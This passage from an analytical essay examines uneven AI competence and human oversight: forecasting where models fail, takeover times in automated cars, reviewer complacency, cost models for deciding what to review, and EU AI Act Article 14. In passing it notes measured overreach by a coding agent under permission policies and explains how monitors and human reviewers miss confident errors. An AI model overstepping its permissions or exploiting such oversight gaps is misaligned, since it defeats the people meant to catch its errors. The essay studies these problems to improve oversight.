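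That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the gap of 0.013 comes from 500 sampled pairs and simulated beliefs. The same scores more firmly support another finding, that people would have given each model about a 60% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong. With penalties that uneven, the score almost entirely reflects people's average doubt about those questions, and the scores were only 0.38 to 0.39. People had little information, since they saw one answer at a time from an unnamed model. A regular user sees many more answers, but Gans's analysis suggests that even this experience accumulates slowly when the tasks are varied.

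### Predicting success from what a task demands

A program can compare a new task with thousands of earlier ones, which no user can do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built such a program, which starts from what each task demands. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*.

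Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating questions, each from 0 to "5 or above". Most cover abilities or knowledge, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, or working out what other people believe. Two others record how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model followed their written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers also recorded how easy each answer is to guess, since lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can make a system look more capable than it is.

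A system's profile uses the same scales, and its ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task needs 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for this. The comparison also shows why the system would probably fail, which a success rate doesn't.

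To make forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program on the ratings for each of 15 language models. They tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and finally whole benchmarks that it had not seen in training. The scores below give the chance that the program ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average accuracy for every question.

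| Test questions | Average over the 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI's o1 | Rival method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks, but its predictions worsened more on unfamiliar ones. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks.

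Forecasts like these could save the medical team hours of checking on its 200 drug trials, although it would still have to check more than half the papers. The assistant copies 5% of papers wrongly, and a six-minute check is worthwhile when a paper's chance of error is above 2%, so without forecasts the team has to check all 200. If its forecasts are as good as those for new tasks, and the risk scores of correct and incorrect papers follow two overlapping bell curves, the team could skip the 85 or so safest papers, check the other 115 and miss about one of the ten errors. With forecasts as weak as those for new benchmarks, it would have to check about 142. These forecasts are for benchmark questions with definite answers, and forecasts for copying tables from medical papers could be better or worse.

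The program predicts success rates for groups of questions much better than it predicts success on single questions. Its predicted rates differed from the actual rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks. If it gives each of 100 questions a 90% chance of success, roughly 90 of the answers will be right, but the forecasts don't identify which ones will be wrong. They are good enough for setting a level of automation for each function or defining an operating domain, but are a weaker basis for selective delegation when one error could be serious.

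On new benchmarks, forecast accuracy fell most for models that reason at length before answering, such as o1. Zhou and colleagues think this is mainly because they had too few very hard questions to show where such models fail, and because the 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands untested. If so, a larger and harder set of tests would restore the accuracy. The failures of reasoning models may also depend on something the scales don't measure. The study's newest models date from around the start of 2025, so it can't show whether today's systems are easier or harder to forecast.

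The limits of competence also have to be tested separately for each model. In Mathur and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was strong on condensed matter physics and weaker on nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest on neuroscience and weaker on fundamental physics. A laboratory that switches models can't assume its old rules about what to delegate still apply.

### Can a system predict its own success?

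If a system could tell when it was likely to fail, people might not need to map its limits in advance. Level 3 cars and the upper autonomy levels for AI agents both depend on this ability. The evidence on whether language models have it is less direct than the evidence on outside forecasts.

One of Zhou and colleagues' scales measures how much a question requires a model to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. Success rates fell steeply as this demand rose, reaching 50% at around level 3 or 4, and differed little between models. Models that reason at length were clearly better than the others at identifying relevant information, so reasoning may have improved self-knowledge less than other abilities. But answering a question about the limits of knowledge is different from predicting whether one's own next answer will be right.

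Mineault and colleagues describe a failure of self-monitoring in their chess exercise. Claude Code could see the results of its work and had already imported software that checks whether a chess position is legal. After several failed attempts, a programmer would have used that software to find the errors, but Claude Code kept writing positions by hand.

They also look for signs of error recovery in how success falls as tasks get longer. If a task has $n$ steps, the system succeeds at each with probability $p$, and it can never repair a mistake, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. The length it can handle with 80% success is then a fixed share of the length it can handle with 50% success:

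$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

Early models were near this figure. The ratio has stayed at about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and for people it is 0.04. A lower ratio means success falls more slowly on very long tasks, as it would for someone who notices and fixes mistakes. Mineault and colleagues conclude that newer models make fewer errors per step but haven't become better at recovering from them.

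Uneven competence could lower the ratio without any recovery. Suppose a system is weak at some kinds of task and strong at others. It fails most tasks of the kinds it is weak at, even fairly short ones, so its successes on long tasks are mostly of the kinds it is strong at, and its overall success rate falls more slowly than $p^n$ predicts. We therefore can't use the ratio to distinguish a system that monitors itself from one that is merely uneven.

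Developers can use signals other than an AI system's assessment of its own work. Gans mentions signals such as whether a search found supporting documents, which developers can compare with actual results in each field. In his model, an imperfect signal still has some value, but that value shrinks toward zero as the signal gets noisier.

Researchers could test this directly by asking a model for its chance of success before each task and comparing its forecasts with those of an outside program on the same tasks. Developers could reasonably let the model decide when to ask for help if its forecasts were better, but they should leave that decision to the program if the program's were better.

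### Where the weak spots come from

A theory of what causes uneven competence could help people predict weaknesses they haven't tested for. Gans attributes errors to gaps in what a system has learned, and Mineault and colleagues suggest where to expect those gaps. Training data mostly record what people said and did, and rarely the thinking behind it, such as how they noticed a mistake or dropped a bad plan. Developers' published tests also underrepresent these abilities, so the resulting weaknesses often escape notice. If this is right, people should trust systems least on work that depends on unrecorded thinking. Mineault and colleagues support the idea with examples rather than a test, and it is too general to predict which drug trial an assistant will copy wrongly.

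*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) looks for causes of uneven competence in a task small enough to understand completely. In each round, a small neural network receives a board of four weights placed in five slots. The total weight in the first slot determines whether the board is low, neutral or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board doesn't change it. The network has to predict the chances that the next board will be low, neutral or high, which depend on the switch. To do this well, it has to add up the weights in the first slot and keep track of the switch.

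The networks' predictions were nearly perfect on ordinary sequences, but on sequences that Tsiokos constructed to test them, the worst error was about as large as if the network had the switch backwards. In a later series of runs, he checked all 24,435 possible sets of slot totals. Three networks that differed only in their random starting point and random training examples misread 58, 328 and 87 of them. Of these 473 misreadings, 433 fell in narrow bands around the cutoffs between low and neutral and between neutral and high. Those bands contain only 4% of the boards.

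The networks' competence was uneven, but someone who knew the rules could have guessed where to look for errors. The number of errors varied more than fivefold between networks, but nearly all of them were in the same places. Nobody has a comparable list of cutoffs for a language model.

Tsiokos also changed one feature of the networks at a time and kept the training examples the same, so gaps in the training data can't explain the differences that followed:

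- Some networks learned to report the slot totals but didn't feed them into their predictions. When Tsiokos connected the two, misreadings in the three networks fell from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39.
- He gave other networks the exact totals. When each possible total had its own input, they made 0, 0 and 2 misreadings. When the same totals arrived as plain numbers, they made 317, 121 and 10.
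- He also took networks that added up perfectly and trained them further on prediction alone. After a single training step, they were right on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences. The totals stayed exact when he prevented the prediction training from altering the part that did the adding.

So a system can have the right information and still fail to use it, a possibility Gans excludes by assuming ideal use of every knowledge point. The last experiment also undermines his assumption that a new version is never worse anywhere. If further training can damage an existing skill in large systems too, developers need to retest old strengths after every update.

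These networks have about 40,000 parameters and learned one artificial task, so the results suggest what to look for in a language model but don't show how often it happens there. Even with complete knowledge of the task, Tsiokos could not find the source of 19 of the 42 clear failures examined.

### Unpredictable or unmapped?

Some failures may be chance, in the sense that the same system would succeed if it tried the same task again. No map can predict those. Let $p_i$ be the share of many attempts at task $i$ that succeed, and $\bar{p}$ the average over all tasks. The total variation in success and failure then has two parts:

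$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \text{Var}(p_i) + E\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

The first part is the unevenness between tasks, which a good enough map could capture completely. The second part is chance within each task.

Suppose a system always succeeds on 60% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the other 40%, so that it succeeds 80% of the time overall. Even a perfect map of which tasks belong to each group would score only 0.875 on the measure that Zhou and colleagues used, because nobody can say which attempts in the uncertain group will fail. Their 0.84 would then be close to the best possible score. If every task were instead a certain success or a certain failure, the best possible score would be 1, and 0.84 would fall well short of it. Their results don't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

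Even so, much of the unevenness looks predictable, even where it hasn't yet been mapped. A simple program given 19 facts about a question forecasts success far better than average accuracy does, and it keeps over half of that advantage on entirely new benchmarks. In Tsiokos's experiment, nearly all the misreadings were in a small, recognizable region. For whole kinds of work, even plain success rates are informative, such as those of OpenAI's agents on monitoring and serving code. But current maps are too coarse to identify most individual failures, and each new model makes them partly out of date.

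An experiment could settle how much better the maps can get. Researchers would give a current system a large set of real tasks, many times each, to measure the $p_i$ and calculate the ceiling. Before seeing the results, experienced users, an outside program and the system itself would each forecast the system's success on every task. The set would include kinds of work new to all the forecasters, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with the system's next version. If the best forecasts on unfamiliar work approached the ceiling as the program learned from more past tests, the limits of competence could be known in advance, and only funding the tests would remain. If the forecasts stayed far below the ceiling no matter how many past tests the program had, users would have to treat each new kind of work as unreliable until they had checked it themselves.

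## Can people do the supervising that a level assigns them?

When nobody can predict where a system will fail, a person has to catch its failures as they happen. Every intermediate level gives somebody a job like this, such as watching the road, taking over on request or approving each action. If people can't do these jobs, the system is in effect running at a higher level than its label.

### Routine work and recovery from failure

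Wickens's trade-off model predicts that a higher degree of automation (higher levels or later stages) helps while the machine works but hurts when it fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect" because a taller tree falls harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 test of the prediction, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

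For each experiment, they ranked the versions of the machine by degree of automation and ranked the results by how good they were. They then measured how well the two orders agreed, using Kendall's tau. If $C$ pairs of versions come in the same order on both lists, $D$ pairs come in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means that every step up in automation went with a better result, and −1 means that every step went with a worse one. The averages were:

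| Outcome | Experiments | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

(For workload, a negative value means that people felt less burdened.)

The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared machines that only gather and analyze information with machines that also help choose an action. There, $\tau$ was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, probably because people who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of what is going on. For the medical team reviewing 200 drug trials, this favors an assistant that fills in the table of results and leaves the choice of trials to the team.

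These figures show how consistent the effect was but not how large, because the experiments rarely reported effect sizes. The ranks record only whether one version did significantly better than another. The recovery measure also covers complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the whole task by hand. A wrong answer from a language model differs from such a breakdown because it can look like normal operation.

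### Do experts show the same effect?

Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, whose wider case against levels appeared earlier, looked separately at the other four:

| Participants | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their specialty | Worse routine performance, no effect on situation awareness |
| Active-duty military personnel with a futuristic task | No effect on routine performance or situation awareness |
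| Air traffic controllers | No effect on any of six measures, including recovery |
| Airline pilots | Better routine performance, the only outcome measured |

They conclude that there is little evidence for the trade-off in complex work, though they accept that it may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. Their table does remove most of the support that the meta-analysis seemed to give for the trade-off in expert work. But it includes only one study of recovery, the one with air traffic controllers, so it is also very weak evidence that the trade-off doesn't affect experts.

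In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of help from a computer. More automation did not detectably change the crews' workload or how well they handled failures, and their situation awareness improved.

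Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test, because the fault was a plant valve that failed to close, while the computer guiding the crew through its procedures kept working. A working computer that helps people manage faults might well improve their response. A comparable case for the medical team would be a published trial with faked data, which the assistant copies perfectly. Spotting the fraud wouldn't show whether the team can spot columns the assistant had swapped.

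They also criticize the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

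Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier table gives the nuclear experiment a zero for routine performance, but Wickens and colleagues quote the published paper as having no measure of routine performance. If both describe the same experiment, as they appear to, that zero shouldn't count as evidence about routine work.

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), where they stood by their skeptical conclusions and warned designers that evidence for the effect in complex work is still lacking. They are right about the lack of evidence. The student experiments are better at showing cause and effect, because researchers changed the degree of automation and then made the automation fail. The nuclear experiment gives a better picture of how trained people behave in realistic conditions, but it used a reliable aid. The medical team needs to know how often experts notice a wrong answer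 from an aid they have come to trust, and neither type of experiment shows this.

### The automation conundrum

Endsley named the broader problem the "automation conundrum": the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to have the information they need and to take over when they must. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an American expert committee, treats this as a general finding that may apply to AI.

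Complacency, the loss of skills through disuse, and competing work all make it harder for people to supervise automation. The National Academies committee points out that automation is often meant to free people for other tasks, so it encourages them to look away. A person who watched an assistant closely enough to catch every error would gain little time from using it.

Intermediate levels are supposed to prevent this by keeping the person involved. According to the committee, they leave people with better situation awareness than full automation does, but the improvement is generally too small to solve the problem.

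Some invented numbers show what the conundrum does and doesn't imply. If a machine makes errors at rate $e$ and its supervisor catches a share $c$ of them, the rate of errors that get through is

$$u = e(1-c)$$

Suppose the research assistant gets 5% of papers wrong and an alert reviewer catches 80% of those errors, so 1% of papers are wrong in the finished table. A new version gets only 1% wrong, but because errors are now rarer, the reviewer gets careless and catches only 20% of them. The finished table is then wrong for 0.8% of papers, hardly better than before, although the assistant makes a fifth as many errors. A team that assumed the reviewer still caught 80% would expect 0.2%.

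More reliable automation can still be worth having. At worst, a reviewer who caught 80% of a machine's errors will catch none, and five times as many will get through. If a better machine makes less than a fifth as many errors, fewer will get through even with no reviewer. But it is a mistake to assume that a supervisor's performance, measured with one version of a machine, will stay the same with a better one.

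### Taking over a car

Driving offers the most measurements of supervisors at work. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time is the time between an alert, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds across the studies, but the averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to almost 20. The slowest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

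Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much each circumstance matters. Their baseline is an urgent takeover from a car at Level 3 or above. The car sounds an alert, and the driver is looking at something else but not holding it, and has no other traffic to consider.

| Situation | Estimated average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 |
| Car at Level 2 | 1.62 |
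| No audible alert | 2.66 |
| Vibrating alert added | 1.80 |
| Driver holding a device | 2.71 |
| Other road users to consider | 2.58 |
| Low urgency | 3.43 |

Drivers of more automated cars were about half a second slower, which supports Philip Koopman's claim that attention gets worse as automation gets better, but only weakly, because Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away and Level 2 drivers aren't. Evidence from Level 2 alone is less clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, and studies disagree about whether partial automation changes mental workload.

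Two or three seconds is only the time to the driver's first deliberate movement. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, that researchers usually count a driver as having taken over once the steering wheel turns by 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by 10%. A driver can do either before understanding what is happening. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds' warning, in which a car at 120 kilometers an hour (75 miles an hour) covers about 230 meters. One study found that drivers given 7 seconds still understood the situation poorly.

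Across a set of experiments, Liang and colleagues found that the recommended warning time was on average 6 seconds longer than drivers took to respond. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Koopman estimates that a driver needs 10 to 30 seconds to re-engage fully, which is longer than most of these recommendations, but full re-engagement demands more than a first movement of the wheel.

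The averages also leave out the worst failures. In some experiments, there were drivers who never reacted. These drivers have no takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues say the reported means exclude them. If 95 out of 100 drivers respond after 2.7 seconds on average and the other five never respond, the published average is still 2.7 seconds. Takeover times are also skewed, because a minority of drivers need far longer than the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data can't be used to estimate the likelihood of a crash.

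Simulators could also make drivers look slower than they are. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, that took an average of only 1.14 seconds. But the drivers were probably testing the cars and watching for trouble. An ordinary owner who has commuted for a year without incident is likely to be slower.

Liang and colleagues argue that cars should not give every driver the same amount of warning. The car would use cameras and sensors in the cabin to predict how long the driver will need to take over in the current traffic, then add a buffer. More time isn't always better, because drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. This is a sensible way to fit the job to the person, but it depends on the car detecting well ahead what it can't handle. At 120 kilometers an hour, the car must detect a problem 500 meters away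 to give a 15-second warning.

### What a reviewer adds to an AI system

People reviewing an AI system's work usually have more time than drivers, because a coding agent can wait while a reviewer spends ten minutes understanding a change. But drivers in most of these experiments had an alarm, while the user of a language model normally has to notice the error without one. Takeover times are therefore a poor guide to how well people review AI output. Reviewers with enough time may still not look closely, or may miss the mistake even when they do.

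In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments comparing people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to improve on that benchmark when the people outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI outperformed the people. The AI systems tested are now outdated, but simple arithmetic suggests that the pattern will hold for newer ones.

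Suppose a reviewer can reject an AI system's answer and replace it. The system is wrong at rate $e$. The reviewer rejects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the right ones, and the replacement is right with probability $h$. Reviewing changes the accuracy by

$$e\,c\,h - (1-e)\,f\,(1-h)$$

The first term counts errors that the reviewer corrects, and the second counts right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. Take a reviewer with $c = 0.6$, $f = 0.1$ and $h = 0.7$. If the system alone is right 80% of the time, review raises accuracy to 86%. If the system is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer working just as hard lowers it to about 94%. Review lowers accuracy once the system alone is right more than about 93% of the time.

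When a system is better at the work than its supervisor, the supervisor can do harm by replacing its right answers with wrong ones. This is easy to avoid if the supervisor can only approve or block actions. An approver who wrongly blocks a coding agent delays it, but the agent can still explain its action, run a test or try another way. Approval therefore has an advantage over correction in such cases.

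It is harder to establish whether approvers block the right actions. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of permission requests. They may have been rubber-stamping, but if only 3% of the requests were bad, a perfect approver would have rejected the same share. Without an independent judgment of which requests deserved rejection, the figure can't show carelessness. The experiment on permission policies did measure the agent's overreach, and it suggests that approving actions one at a time can do some good. It doesn't show whether people would stay as careful after weeks of harmless requests.

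The answer under review also affects the reviewer's judgment. The slides *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, on high-consequence systems, warn that AI directs people's attention and influences their decisions, which leads to additional errors. Someone who sees the assistant's two figures before opening the paper may look for those numbers, find them, and move on without reading the column headings. Reviewers may then be most likely to miss plausible errors, which also do the most harm later.

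### What unevenness adds

An ordinary reliable machine makes people careless about everything. An uneven one can also make them careful in the wrong places.

People with limited time check the work that looks hard. This habit is sensible with a human colleague, but with an uneven AI system it can find fewer errors than checking at random. Suppose a reviewer has 100 pieces of work containing ten errors, and time to check half. If a person did the work, perhaps eight of the errors are in the half that looks harder, and a reviewer who checks that half carefully finds all eight. If an uneven system did it, seven of the errors might be in the half that looks easy. Checking the harder-looking half then finds three, while checking 50 pieces at random would find five on average.

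A model's success on hard tasks makes this mistake more tempting, as it did for the participants in Vafa and colleagues' study who came to trust a model's arithmetic. In terms of the conundrum, the model's reliability on one kind of task makes the user less attentive on another.

People are best able to catch an AI system's failures on easy tasks. Anyone who knows chess can see that a position is impossible, provided they look at it. On hard tasks, a reviewer may study a long proof or an unfamiliar piece of code and still not see the mistake. Reminders to pay attention could therefore help only with easy tasks. For hard ones, the reviewer needs a test, a second expert or a better explanation.

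The reviewer's usefulness therefore changes from task to task. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time on four-fifths of its work and 60% of the time on the rest, which averages 91.2%. If the reviewer from the earlier example checks everything, with the same abilities on every task, overall accuracy rises by about one percentage point, because the corrections on weak tasks barely outweigh the good answers spoiled on strong ones. Reviewing only the weak fifth raises accuracy by three points and takes a fifth of the effort, but someone has to know which fifth is weak. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists the opaqueness of AI's limitations among the new difficulties for people who work with it.

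Laboratory experiments may understate how well people can supervise automation. In most of them the automation fails at random, so participants can learn how often it fails but not when to expect a failure. Air traffic controllers and pilots learn when a real aid is unreliable and watch it more closely then. Users of an AI system can do the same where its weaknesses follow a pattern they can recognize.

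### Training, displays and better-chosen cases

Optimists argue that supervision fails because supervisors' jobs are badly designed, and that better-designed jobs would restore most of supervision's value. Good evidence supports parts of this argument.

Practice helps people take over faster. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first, a large improvement given that the average response took under three seconds. Drivers who could anticipate the request to take over were about half a second faster. It would be reasonable to let supervisors experience failures before they are responsible for catching real ones. But most of these gains came within a single experiment, where drivers had recently seen a failure and knew another might come. Someone who gets quicker at spotting swapped columns through training will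 not necessarily get quicker at spotting a figure taken from the wrong month.

Another remedy is to give people some of the work to do themselves. The National Academies committee reviews experiments on adaptive automation in which periods of manual control made people more engaged, improved the joint performance of person and machine, and preserved skills. The medical team could copy the figures from 20 of its 200 papers by hand before looking at the assistant's. This would keep the reviewers in practice, prevent the assistant's answers from influencing theirs, and provide an independent check on its accuracy. But with an error rate of 5%, they should expect only one error among the 20, so the sample would measure accuracy very roughly.

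Displays can help too. In the driving model, an audible alert saved half a second, and a vibrating one saved about a third of a second more. When a system gives advice, designers try to show how it reached that advice. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, cites an experiment with an imperfect aid for keeping aircraft apart as evidence that such transparency has benefits. The National Academies committee is more guarded, because it expects people to monitor AI systems poorly and transparency helps only once someone is paying attention to the system. A display therefore also has to attract attention at the right moment, but nothing triggers it to do so when an error goes unrecognized.

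The most promising proposal is to review fewer cases and choose them better, because it deals with the cause of complacency. Reviewers have more reason to stay alert when they find errors more often. With the forecasts described earlier, the medical team could check 115 papers containing about nine of the ten errors, so roughly one in 13 would be wrong instead of one in 20. If better forecasts let the team find nine errors by checking only 30 papers, nearly one check in three would find an error. The drawback is that nobody checks the remaining papers, so any errors in them get through. Checking a few randomly chosen papers as well would at least show whether the forecasts were getting worse.

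Managers can also plant known errors among the results, which keeps errors from becoming rare and measures how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is about 70%. If the same reviewer finds seven real errors, there were probably about ten, so about three remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to see as the real ones, and managers can't plant examples of a weakness that nobody has discovered.

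These remedies are most convincing where a person can judge the result and has time to do it. They help much less when a driver has two seconds to recognize an unannounced failure, or when a reviewer couldn't have done the work and can't test it.

### An experiment on supervising uneven systems

The dispute over the nuclear operators shows that an informative experiment would need professionals doing their normal work, automation that itself fails, and researchers who know the right answer to every case. The work would also need to last for weeks, so that trust and boredom have time to develop.

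Researchers could isolate the effect of unevenness by giving two groups of reviewers AI output with the same overall error rate. Most errors would fall on tasks that professionals consider hard in the first group's output, and on tasks they consider easy in the second's. The researchers would need to vary which tasks contain errors without making the errors harder to detect, for example by using the same types of error in both groups. If the second group missed more errors, that would suggest unevenness makes supervision worse, beyond the effect of ordinary complacency. If both groups did equally well, the evidence from older kinds of automation would be a fair guide to AI.

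Other groups would test the remedies by reviewing only cases that a forecasting program had selected, or by working with planted errors. Researchers would also need results for the AI alone and the professionals alone, because a reviewer who catches many errors may spoil even more good answers. The main outcomes would be the number of errors left in the finished work and the hours spent on it.

Such a study is large but feasible. With an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who handles 200 cases a week meets about four errors. Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 errors:

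$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

That is 24 weeks of work per group for one reviewer, or six weeks for four reviewers. In practice it would take longer because reviewers differ. The researchers should then repeat the study with a better version of the AI. If the catch rate fell as the system improved, the automation conundrum would apply to experts reviewing AI, and a level that relied on their review would need a new test with every release. If the catch rate held steady in the groups with selected cases or planted errors, those remedies would have solved much of the problem.

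## How oversight is assigned when competence is uneven

Careful review takes time, so an organization that uses an AI system has to decide which parts of the system's work people will review. It can decide based on the system as a whole, the type of task, the possible consequences or the individual case.

| Rule | What sets the amount of oversight | What the organization has to know | How the rule fails |
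|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | One level or risk class for everything the system does | The system's overall reliability or risk | People review too much strong work or too little weak work |
| Type of task | A level for each kind of work | Which kinds the system does badly, and which kind each new task is | Nobody recognizes a weak task |
| Consequences | How much harm an action could do, and whether anyone could undo it | What each action can lead to | Small or hidden errors add up |
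| Referral | A signal from the system or a monitor about the case at hand | How likely the system is to be wrong this time | The system or the monitor is confident and wrong |

The medical team with its 200 drug trials could use any of these rules. It could check all of the assistant's work or none, check only the figures taken from graphs, approve each email before it is sent because sending can't be undone, or check the papers that a forecasting program flags. Organizations can also combine rules. ExxonMobil, for example, rates a system's capability as a whole and then sets the system's permissions by the risk of mistakes.

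### What it is worth to know the weak tasks

This example uses invented figures to show how much the choice of rule can matter. A system fails 0.1% of the time on 90% of its tasks and 20% of the time on the other 10%. A failure costs 100 and a review costs 2. Reviewers catch 80% of failures in time to prevent the damage, and the example generously assumes that they never spoil a right answer.

The average failure rate is

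$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0209$$

so a task costs 2.09 on average if nobody reviews anything. Reviewing everything costs 2 per task plus the fifth of failures that reviewers miss:

$$2 + 0.2 \times 2.09 \approx 2.42$$

A manager who knows only the average will therefore choose no review. But 2.00 of the 2.09 comes from a tenth of the work. Reviewing only the weak type costs

$$0.9 \times 0.001 \times 100 + 0.1 \times (2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times 100) = 0.69$$

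Knowing which tasks the AI does poorly cuts the cost per task by 1.40, or two-thirds. If people recognize only half of those tasks, the saving is halved and the cost per task is 1.39.

The map doesn't have to be precise. Recognizing and reviewing a weak task saves 14 on average, while reviewing a strong task by mistake wastes 1.92. One correct review therefore offsets about seven mistaken ones, so an organization that is unsure about a type of task should usually review it.

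The same figures can be used to compare the rules when a failure costs 10,000, perhaps because nobody can undo it:

| What people review | Cost per task if a failure costs 100 | Cost per task if a failure costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.09 | 209 |
| Everything | 2.42 | 43.8 |
| The weak type | 0.69 | 49.2 |
| Half of the weak tasks | 1.39 | 129 |
| Cases from a mediocre monitor | 1.21 | 109 |
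| Cases from a perfect monitor | 0.46 | 41.8 |

The mediocre monitor refers 60% of failures and 5% of successes to a reviewer, while the perfect monitor refers all failures and no successes. At the lower cost of failure, the perfect monitor saves only 0.23 more per task than the rule based on task type, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which types of task the system does poorly. That is encouraging, because success rates for groups of tasks are easier to forecast than individual failures.

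### When nobody can undo a failure

Let $e$ be the failure rate of a type of task, $L$ the cost of a failure, $c$ the cost of a review and $s$ the share of failures that reviewers catch. Review is worthwhile when

$$s\,e\,L > c \quad \text{or} \quad L > \frac{c}{s\,e}$$

In the illustration, that threshold is 12.5 for the weak type and 2,500 for the strong type. If a failure costs less than 12.5, nothing needs a review, and if it costs more than 2,500, everything does. The organization needs the map only between the two thresholds, where only the weak type needs review. A manager who used the average failure rate would switch from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything at a failure cost of about 120, and both choices would be wrong between the thresholds.

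The upper threshold is 200 times the lower one because the weak type fails 200 times as often as the strong type. So the more uneven a system is, the wider the range of consequences over which people need to know its weak spots.

When a failure causes a loss of 10,000, reviewing everything is the best rule that doesn't depend on a monitor. But review alone isn't enough, because failures that reviewers miss account for 41.8 of the 43.8 lost under that rule. Changing the action may help more than adding reviewers. For example, if an agent moves files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, the loss from a mistake may fall from 10,000 to 100, provided somebody notices it in that time.

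Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure of supervision, the product of coverage, detection and remediation. If coverage means the share of failures that reach a reviewer, reviewing the weak type covers 96% of them. Reviewers detect 80% of those and can fix all the failures they detect, so the measure is about 0.77. A company that reviewed only the strong type would review 90% of its tasks but cover 4% of its failures, so the share of work reviewed is a poor guide to how much protection the review gives. If people discover an irreversible failure only after it happens, remediation is zero, and so is the measure. Manheim and Homewood contrast this with bank fraud, where a bank can sometimes reverse the transaction.

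### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. The act's text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, as consolidated in July 2026, requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system.

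Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems classified as high-risk, but it doesn't require the same oversight for every task a system does. A provider (the company that supplies the system) could reasonably recommend light review for tasks the system does well and close review for tasks it does badly, since the risks and context differ. Article 14 doesn't apply to systems outside the high-risk categories, even if they do some tasks very badly.

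The article also depends on the provider knowing where the system is competent and where it isn't. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", notice unexpected performance and decide in any particular situation not to use an output, but it can tell them only about the limitations it knows. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but this awareness doesn't give them the ability to recognize an error.

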